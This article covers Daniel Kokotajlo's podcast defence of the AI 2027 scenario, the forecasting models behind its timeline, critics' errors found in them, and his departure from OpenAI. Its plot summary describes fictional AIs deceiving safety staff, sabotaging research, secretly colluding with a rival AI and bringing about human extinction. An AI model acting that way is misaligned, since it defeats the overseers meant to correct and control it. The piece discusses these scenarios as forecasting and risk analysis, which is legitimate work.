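# Daniel Kokotajlo's defence of AI 2027 on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

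## The interview, the AI 2027 scenario and Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence could overtake humans before 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the five-person team that wrote and published it in April 2025. In the story, an American company automates programming, then AI research itself, and within the year has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially everything. Robots and an automated economy follow. About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

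Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. On 9 September 2025 he defended the *AI 2027* scenario in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, particularly risks from AI. By then, his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can, was 2029. He defended the scenario's order of events and the speed of each step, but not the year in the title.

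### The episode

Luisa Rodriguez hosts the interview, which is episode 225 of the podcast. *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Wiblin and Rodriguez), the show's own feed, gives the release date as 27 October 2025, but *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), a forum post summarising the conversation, has a timestamp of 21 October. The feed is the more reliable source for the audio's release date, since a forum timestamp may only show when somebody started the draft.

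The recording lasts two hours and twelve minutes. After a short introduction, Rodriguez plays the soundtrack of *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), a video that 80,000 Hours had put on YouTube that July. It retells the scenario for 35 minutes and includes objections from several experts. The video later passed 10 million views, according to 80,000 Hours. The other 95 minutes are conversation. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Rodriguez starts with Chinese espionage and the robot economy, moves on to what a better outcome would take, and discusses when AGI might arrive only after an hour and a quarter. The last eight minutes or so are about OpenAI.

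### The plot and its two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly come next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo's co-authors were Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard computer science student. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took roles such as the US president or the Chinese leadership, and on comments from more than 100 people.

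The authors invented OpenBrain, the company at the centre of the scenario, to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. In 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's AI research by 50 per cent. The company keeps the full version to itself and sells a cheaper one, which starts to displace people who work at computers. China begins to nationalise its AI research. Agent-2, which never stops training, arrives in January 2027, and in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the files of numbers that let anyone run a copy.

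Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. It is clearly better at programming than the best human engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, the equivalent of 50,000 top engineers working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English, so the safety staff cannot read its thinking, and they fail to notice that it deceives them to get better scores. Agent-4 follows later in the year. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, so a year's progress takes a week.

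Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and it works against its makers. The safety staff find evidence of this but not proof. Their memo leaks, and a whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits at that decision.

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is vastly superhuman in nearly every field by the end of 2027. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the military, secretly reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and helps to arrange a peace treaty under which both countries hand over to one jointly designed AI. Humanity eventually goes extinct because it is in the way of that AI's pursuit of resources, not because the AI hates people.

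In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, finds that it has been sabotaging research, and shuts it down, losing much of its lead. The company then builds safer systems that reason in English, and by 2028 it has one that is much smarter than any human and shares human goals. Poverty disappears over the next two years, but the ten committee members still control the system.

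The race ending is the authors' best guess at each step. For the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo says, they assumed a tolerable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the plot that could plausibly produce it. He does not recommend this path, which he calls terrifying and says would work out only with a lot of luck. He put the odds of a good future by any route at 25 to 30 per cent, but told Rodriguez not to take the number very seriously.

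### Why a story about 2027 was not a median of 2027

A forecaster who is unsure about a date can summarise the probabilities with the mode, which is the single most likely year, or the median, which is the point with even odds on either side. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 17 per cent in 2028 and 13 per cent in 2029, with the remaining 40 per cent spread thinly over later decades or assigned to "never". The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029 because the probabilities add up to only 47 per cent by the end of 2028.

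Those numbers are invented, but forecasts of AGI tend to have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive much sooner than next year but could arrive much later. Kokotajlo gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would arrive well beyond the next decade or so, which includes the possibility of a long AI winter in which progress stalls. The way AI 2027 was written also pulls its timeline toward the mode. Picking the most plausible continuation at every step produces a story in which nothing takes unusually long, though in practice something usually does.

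In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website to say outright that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. The clarification came seven months after publication, which invites some suspicion, but Rodriguez's question in September supports it, because she describes his median as having moved to 2028 while he was still writing. Yet her episode summary gives 2027 as his median at publication. If the podcast's own staff could make that mistake, the title probably misled many readers too, and the authors bear some of the blame.

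### The objections in the video and the questions in the interview

Podcast listeners hear the experts from the video but not their names. One finds the slowdown ending the least believable part and compares it to a fantasy story, because people slow down a little, ask AI to solve the problem of aligning AI, and it simply works. Another argues that the public would accept neither ending, so democratic influence would have to collapse before either could happen. A third has been hearing for 12 to 15 years that AGI is just around the corner, and expects it to take at least another decade and probably much more.

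The other experts mainly dispute the pace. One expects a longer gap between automated research engineering and radically superhuman AI than AI 2027 depicts, one guesses at a date around 2031, and one says there is no trend that anybody can literally extrapolate to full automation. Floyd tells viewers that none of these experts doubts a wild future is coming and that they differ over when. That summary understates their objections, because the complaints about alignment and democracy have nothing to do with dates, and a longer gap after automation would give governments time to react, which they never have in the story.

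Rodriguez does not raise these objections with Kokotajlo afterwards, although his remark about luck partly concedes the one about alignment. She is a sympathetic interviewer who recommends the video warmly, says she shares many of his beliefs, and ends by thanking him for his sacrifices. Her employer is also open about its position. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd wrote that they wanted the video to convey that superintelligence is plausible, might come soon and is not on track to go well.

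She presses Kokotajlo on the doubts an intelligent listener would have. She says the theft of the weights sounds like a spy film, and asks whether anyone would really turn car factories over to robots. She also asks why lobbyists, regulation and human slowness wouldn't hold AI back, as they usually do with new technology. Her sharpest question comes when Kokotajlo says he is evenly split on whether AI progress will speed up or run short of resources first. She asks how that can fit with a median as early as 2029. He answers that he is not sure there is an intuitive explanation, and refers her to his team's model. The model had already drawn detailed published criticism, but she raises none of it. The superhuman coder, the milestone whose arrival date the model was built to predict, comes up only in the video.

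### Leaving OpenAI

Kokotajlo speaks as a former OpenAI insider, and people listen to him in large part because of how he left. Time reported that he joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher, and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* dates his resignation to April 2024. On his forum profile, he writes that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

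OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper, who saw it, reported for Vox that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo declined, though his equity made up roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time put its value at about $2 million.

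OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after the terms became public. A spokesman said in a statement carried by Windows Central that the company had never taken away vested equity and never would, that it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork, and that it was releasing former employees from it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the provision on cancelling equity should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though the episode is inconsistent about this. Rodriguez says in the 80,000 Hours audio that his refusal meant giving up millions of dollars, the web transcript has "risking giving up", and near the end he corrects her and says that he got to keep the equity.

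Kokotajlo's account of the decision is less heroic than the retellings. He says OpenAI paid so well that his children would have been fine either way, so the question was whether to have the money to give away. He was "very tempted to just take the money". He could also have signed, criticised the company anyway, and counted on it not to sue. He and his wife decided to take a stand. He had just left a company that he thought was on a path to ruin for itself and the world within about five years, and it was asking him to keep quiet about that. He still does not know whether he made the right choice. In a forum thread started by simeon_c, one commenter had also asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than what the money could have done as donations.

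He used that freedom in June 2024, when he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI without retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that nearly half the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left within months.

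Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth in order to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he means what he says. It also fits badly with the common claim that short timelines are hype from AI companies trying to attract investors. It is not evidence that his dates are right, because people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. His earlier forecasts are more direct evidence of his accuracy. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario that anticipated chatbots' chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, along with many things that did not happen. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so any skill it shows did not come from inside knowledge.

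Kokotajlo's inside knowledge was 17 months old by the time of the interview. He conjectures that the length of task an AI can complete tracks the length of the tasks its developers trained it on, but adds that he can't verify this because he no longer works at an AI company. For much else he relies on conversations with people who still do. He doesn't fully trust them, because he thinks many of them overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

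That dependence on private conversations is related to his argument for transparency. Only the companies and the people they choose to tell know what AI can do and what it will soon do. He says a six-month delay in informing the public matters little while progress is slow, since any breakthrough soon appears in a product, but would be unacceptable if a company had automated its AI research. He wants companies to publish their internal capabilities, their projections and the warning signs they see, and to investigate odd behaviour openly. He gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had begun looking up Musk's opinions before answering.

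Whistleblowers are the last resort when no such rules exist, and in *AI 2027* the public learns of Agent-4 only from a whistleblower. Kokotajlo wants every employee to know they have a legal right to talk privately to certain government agencies or watchdogs. In September 2025 he did not think the United States had anything like that. He believed the law already protected some disclosures to Congress, though he noted that he is not a lawyer. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, had been before the Senate since May.

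Twenty days after the recording, California's governor signed SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models. It barred their developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and it required the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. For those employees, the law came close to what Kokotajlo had asked for. It did not cover public criticism by former employees, which OpenAI's agreement had restricted in his case. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a second interview with him from July 2026, list whistleblower protections among the policies he still wants people in government to pursue.

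## How AI 2027 dated the superhuman coder, and the errors critics found

Everything in the scenario after March 2027 follows from the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set out two ways of estimating its arrival date in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement they released with its code alongside the scenario. Nikola Jurkovic worked on the forecast but not on the scenario.

AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder by what a company could do with it. Using 5 per cent of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers would have 30,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes its best engineer a month. The agents must be able to work in any researcher's specialism.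 Coding here means building experiments, not choosing which ones to run, so a superhuman coder alone would not automate AI research.

### Two forecasting methods

Time-horizon extension extrapolates a trend that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measured how long software tasks took skilled people and which of those tasks AI models could complete. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. In March 2025 the forecasters put the current horizon at 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the later figure came from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5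 months.

They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months. Lifland chose 10 working years on METR's scale, to allow for the differences between METR's tests and real engineering. They also assigned probabilities to different shapes of the trend. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doubling, 45 per cent to doublings that get quicker and 10 per cent to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10 per cent respectively.

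Benchmarks-and-gaps starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score on five of these tasks, then added the time needed to get from there to real work at an AI company. Lifland's largest gap was 18 months for handling longer tasks. He added about 7 months for becoming cheap and fast enough, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 3 for large codebases, about 3 for working on several projects and learning a company's specialised work, and 5.5 for anything he had not thought of. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the model shortens them as AI speeds up research. Lifland trusted this method more because it estimates the gaps explicitly instead of accounting for them with a very high time-horizon threshold.

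| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | Aug 2027 (Oct 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | Feb 2029 (Apr 2026 to 2052) | none | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | Dec 2028 (Dec 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | Mar 2030 (Feb 2026 to 2095) | none | none |
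| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The table gives each median, followed by the range to which the forecaster assigned an 80 per cent chance. The last row adds judgement about factors outside the models, such as geopolitics. The May figures are Lifland's revision, made after Peter Johnson examined the code and pointed out problems with it.

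### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the supplement and used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method. It roughly accepted the others' date for matching the best humans on RE-Bench. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch traced most of the disagreement to four of the gaps, which together added 39 months to the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates.

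Working without ready-made feedback accounted for 14 of those months. Developers train AI on signals such as whether a program passes its tests, but a real project may come with only a vague description of what it should do. Schwarz argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers will struggle to produce training data for it or check the results much faster than that. Unforeseen difficulties added 10 months. Schwarz thought the most likely of these was coordination, since a team of agents has to divide up the work and then combine the results.

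FutureSearch also added 8 months because it doubted that AI would move smoothly from small edits to changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000. It added the last 7 months because it expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the others had relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold.

These reasons are plausible, but nobody could measure most of these gaps in 2025. Forecasters who agreed on the method and its starting point still gave medians about five years apart, and that spread is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single median.

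### How the shape of the curve sets the date

In the time-horizon method, going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, takes 10 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, the doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028.

Now suppose each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in all. Ten doublings take about 29 months, which leads to August 2027.

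| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer on the steady curve, but only 8 months longer on the accelerating one. If the curve is accelerating, the forecast date therefore depends little on how capable a superhuman coder must be.

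These figures leave out the model's other adjustments. It adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI systems in-house than they have released. It also moves the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research. The published medians come from thousands of simulations that draw most of these numbers from ranges.

### The objection to the accelerating curve

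A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, in June 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered briefly at the time and paid him $500 for the mistakes he found. The team published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the doublings mount up, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. By December 2028 the curve has reached an infinite time horizon, and the starting horizon plays no part in that date. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work in March 2025 would still pass any threshold, however high, before 2029. When titotal asked the formula for the horizon in 2030, it returned a complex number.

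The full simulation also includes steady and slowing curves, which weaken the effect. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026. Johnson had already complained that current AI capabilities hardly affected the model's results. Lifland first defended the model because the medians did move, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably at very short horizons.

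The December reply argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a weaker AI belongs earlier on the curve, where doublings are slower. This is a sound answer to the nanosecond example. It also means the date of the infinite horizon depends on only two inputs, the 4.5-month first doubling time and the 10 per cent by which each later doubling shortens.

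The April model attached no uncertainty to the 10 per cent. When Lifland added some in May, his medians moved by only about a month. Changing the central value would matter more. At 5 per cent, Jurkovic's threshold takes 36 months instead of 29, and Lifland's takes 51 instead of 37. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said he had chosen the original value crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable. The host asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately get an infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on a trend and how to extend it.

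The team nevertheless thinks it should have given acceleration more than 45 per cent. One argument is that an AI better than people at every task would succeed however long the task takes a person. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling cannot reach in a finite time. The other argument is that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes carry over from one long task to another, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should require fewer new abilities than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

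Even if both arguments are right, they show only that growth must accelerate eventually, while the model has it accelerating from a 15-minute horizon. Lifland's own intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons between weeks and months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found the formula too aggressive at short horizons. Seven of the ten doublings to Jurkovic's threshold happen at horizons below one working week, so this is a serious weakness in the case for 2027.

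Johnson also thought the forecasters had counted the same evidence twice. They cited METR's recent faster doublings as a reason to expect acceleration. But they separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research, which could explain the faster doublings without any change in the underlying curve. Lifland regards the two as distinct effects. The team now accepts that the recent data are weak evidence for acceleration and relies on its conceptual arguments instead.

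### Tests against past data

titotal ran the formulas backwards to see whether they reproduced the past. The progress multiplier, which measures how much faster research goes with AI than without it, came out at about 0.6 for 2022. A value of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model implied that AI had been holding research back. The accelerating curve, with these speed-ups included, also missed METR's record of past time horizons badly. The steady curve came closer, without fitting well.

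A bug caused much of this. Lifland expected the multiplier to rise from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and he meant the part above 1 to grow at a constant percentage rate. At the halfway point, the multiplier should have been 1.87. The code applied the constant rate to the whole multiplier and got 3.06, so simulated research ran much too fast before the superhuman coder arrived. When the code was run backwards, the same error pushed the multiplier below 1. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months.

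With the fix, the accelerating curve matched the past much better and the steady curve matched the earliest models worse. The team says the good match is largely luck, because nobody had run the test before publication. Matching the past is also weak evidence for a forecast. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team agreed that many futures fit the data.

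Lifland's May update had already corrected a larger error in the same part of the model. He had assumed that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, software progress goes twice as fast, but discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone. Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon median. Together, the May changes moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the bug fix moved it to November 2029. Most of the delay came from correcting how the model treated research speed-ups, although the curve that reaches infinity had attracted more attention.

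### The graph and the unused benchmark

Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had publicised a graph of an accelerating line running through METR's data, but titotal showed that no version of the simulation had produced it. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, whereas the model used 10 per cent. The original graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest models. When new results from OpenAI fell close to the line, Alexander said they seemed to support the prediction. Kokotajlo called them consistent with it but added that it was "way too early to call".

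The team conceded that it should have used a real simulation run or labelled the line as an illustration. It later found that the code behind the graph did not produce the curve the caption described. The team argues in its defence that the line showed longer horizons for 2025 than the model predicted, so comparing new results with the model would have made short timelines look better supported. This answers the suspicion that the graph flattered the forecast, but the team also says the new results were mainly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, and much less about whether the doublings were getting quicker, which was the disputed part.

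Benchmarks-and-gaps had a presentation problem too. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves. The curve also assumed that scores would level off well above the best human's. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve showed AI already close to its maximum score, which he did not believe either. He first wrote that the supplement omitted the forecasters' ranges, then corrected himself after finding them there. The team agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, blamed a shortage of time, and dropped the step from its next model.

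### Whether the model was "bad"

The team accepted most of these specific faults but rejected titotal's description of the timeline models as "bad". With Lifland's inputs, the corrections cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent, which the team still considers too high to ignore. The team had offered rewards for criticism because it expected mistakes, and it paid Johnson $500 as well. It also argued that such errors are normal in a young field, citing an earlier model by Tom Davidson in which fixing key estimates moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030.

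The AI 2027 team also argues more broadly that people cannot avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to start law school is guessing how soon AI will change the profession, even if they don't put a number on it, and the team thinks a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal wanted strong theory or a record of successful prediction before anyone bases life decisions on a model, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team agrees with that recommendation, but says the plans must also hold up if AGI comes soon. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader, agrees with titotal on the technical details but calls him overconfident in dismissing forecasts of this kind.

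The team is right that a 30 per cent chance deserves preparation, but the errors roughly halved the expected wait. In April 2025, the original median was 28 months away and the corrected one was 55 months away. The team also gave readers little warning of how much the supplement depended on intuition until it added a disclaimer in December 2025, long after the scenario had been widely read.

### How much the scenario depended on the model

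The team had a first draft of the story in early 2024, about a year before METR published its trend, so the year 2027 cannot have come from time-horizon extension. Kokotajlo later went over the history with Lifland and wrote that, as they remembered it, the team had chosen 2027 because it was his median for AGI at the time. He had based that median on arguments about training AI for long tasks and on a very crude forerunner of benchmarks-and-gaps. The later modelling and new evidence pushed his median back to 2028.

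By then, moving the story a year would have taken a lot of work and changed few of its implications, so the team left it alone. A comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points out that the scenario's first footnote already said it depicted "something like our mode". The note the team added in November 2025 therefore made an existing disclosure more prominent. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if the model had shown that 2027 was implausible.

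Lifland similarly told AXRP that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that the team did not derive the story's dates from it. He said the forecast took perhaps 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario, and almost none of the people who reviewed the later drafts looked at it.

Errors in the model therefore do not invalidate the reasoning behind the original date. But that reasoning was largely Kokotajlo's judgement about how quickly AI would learn to do long tasks, and the model was the part outsiders could check. He still referred Rodriguez to his team's modelling in September 2025, three months before the team published the size of the bug.

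## Why Kokotajlo's estimate moved to 2029, and how it has moved since

When Rodriguez asks what pushed his median for AGI from 2028 to 2029, Kokotajlo first says, in the 80,000 Hours transcript, that his team had improved its model and that he was going with the new version, which gave a later date. He then cites two METR studies: the time-horizon trend, and a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. Only the trial was new. METR had published the trend before *AI 2027* came out, and the April forecast already relied on it.

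### Extrapolating the trend

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks that take a person from a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster. METR had to estimate how long a person would need for 21 of the tasks. Each AI model tried every task about eight times.

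For each model, METR fitted a curve giving the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones. The 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025.

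Kokotajlo rounds METR's seven-month doubling time to six months and puts the horizon at roughly an hour in September 2025. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes 7.4 doublings. At six months each, that is 44 months, which gives a date of May 2029. One-year tasks need another 3.6 doublings, or nearly two more years. METR's central estimate for one-month tasks was also mid-2029.

An AI's time horizon depends on how reliable it has to be. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

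| Horizon in September 2025 | Doublings to one month | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 17 min (50% success) | 6.2 | Oct 2028 | Jul 2030 |
| 1 hour (Kokotajlo's round figure) | 7.4 | May 2029 | Mar 2031 |
| 25 min (80% success) | 8.6 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2031 |

Kokotajlo says that extending the trend line "a couple years" gives AI that does one-month tasks with 80 per cent reliability. With six-month doublings, reaching that level would take more than four years. Reaching it in two would require a doubling every 2.8 months, which is faster than the rate he had just quoted.

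### The programmer trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

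The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38 per cent.

Kokotajlo calls this "hard mode" for AI, because the programmers knew their large codebases so well. He adds that most had little experience with AI tools, which is only partly right. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, but 93 per cent had used large language models.

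Kokotajlo cares more about the programmers' misjudgement. Some people at AI companies had told him that AI was already doubling the pace of their research, and he took the trial to suggest that "the more bullish people are just wrong". He found this a relief, because if AI that manages one-hour tasks already sped up research noticeably, AI that manages one-month tasks would presumably speed it up a great deal.

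The trial justifies discounting such reports, but not ignoring them. Measured against working without AI, the programmers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. Someone who makes the same proportional error and thinks AI has halved their working time is still saving about a quarter of the time they would need without it.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). New recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR considers both results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It thinks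 AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but has only weak evidence of how much. The slowdown that had reassured Kokotajlo is therefore evidence about the tools of early 2025, but is little guide to later ones.

### An even split and a median of 2029

Kokotajlo expects growth in the computing power used to train AI to slow within a couple of years because even very rich companies run out of money. Growth in training data and research staff may slow too. The slowdown in computing power matters because he thinks training AI on tasks ten times longer takes at least ten times as much of it.

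Two things could speed up progress before resources run short. AI could start doing a large share of the research, or it could become good enough at planning and noticing its own mistakes to handle tasks much longer than any it had trained on. In September 2025 Kokotajlo saw little sign of either. He thought there was about a 50/50 chance that one of them would arrive in time, and he expected the speed-up and the slowdown to fall in roughly the same years.

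Kokotajlo had no intuitive explanation of how such an even split fits with a median of 2029, but a simple example shows how it can. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a speed-up that brings AGI by the end of 2029, and a 50 per cent chance of a plateau that delays it until at least 2033. The median is then the end of 2029. If the chance of a speed-up falls to 45 per cent, the median moves to 2033 or later. Kokotajlo's real distribution is smoother than this, but a small change in his view of whether the speed-up or the plateau comes first could still move his median by years.

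He also gives a 30 to 40 per cent chance that the current approach to building AI peters out over the next few years. His chance of a very late AGI is lower, at 10 to 20 per cent, because he expects the industry's money to buy a new approach. He mentions 2030, 2033 and 2035 as possible dates for one. If AGI comes very late only when the current approach fails, his estimates imply a 25 to 67 per cent chance that such a failure causes a very long delay. He gives little evidence for any part of that range beyond the pace of recent breakthroughs.

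### Whether AI is missing something essential

Some people with much longer timelines think current methods lack something that AGI requires. AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill. It also learns little on the job, because developers largely stop updating a model once they release it, while a new employee keeps improving. If these are fundamental limits, a system could master longer and longer prepared tasks and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job.

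METR's publications contain strong evidence for this view. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who lacks the background that professionals have. When METR tested fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

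METR's trend thus covers the kind of work in which learning on the job matters least. Kokotajlo argues that the missing abilities should not slow the trend, since AI has stayed on the trend without them. That is a fair point about METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that AI can do other work without those abilities.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that claims of this kind have a terrible track record. Experts said deep learning could not reason about causes or use common sense, and a few years later AI was doing both. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will never do something. It is weaker evidence about any particular obstacle, because the obstacles that remain after years of effort may be the hardest. Kokotajlo also doesn't count how many such claims turned out to be right. Predictions that AGI is just around the corner also have a poor record, as one of the experts in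 the 80,000 Hours video complained.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has since compared forecasts more systematically. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored them against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

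Sceptics as a group have clearly forecast progress that was too slow. But AI can practise endlessly on mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It can succeed there and still be seriously weak at learning from scarce or ambiguous experience.

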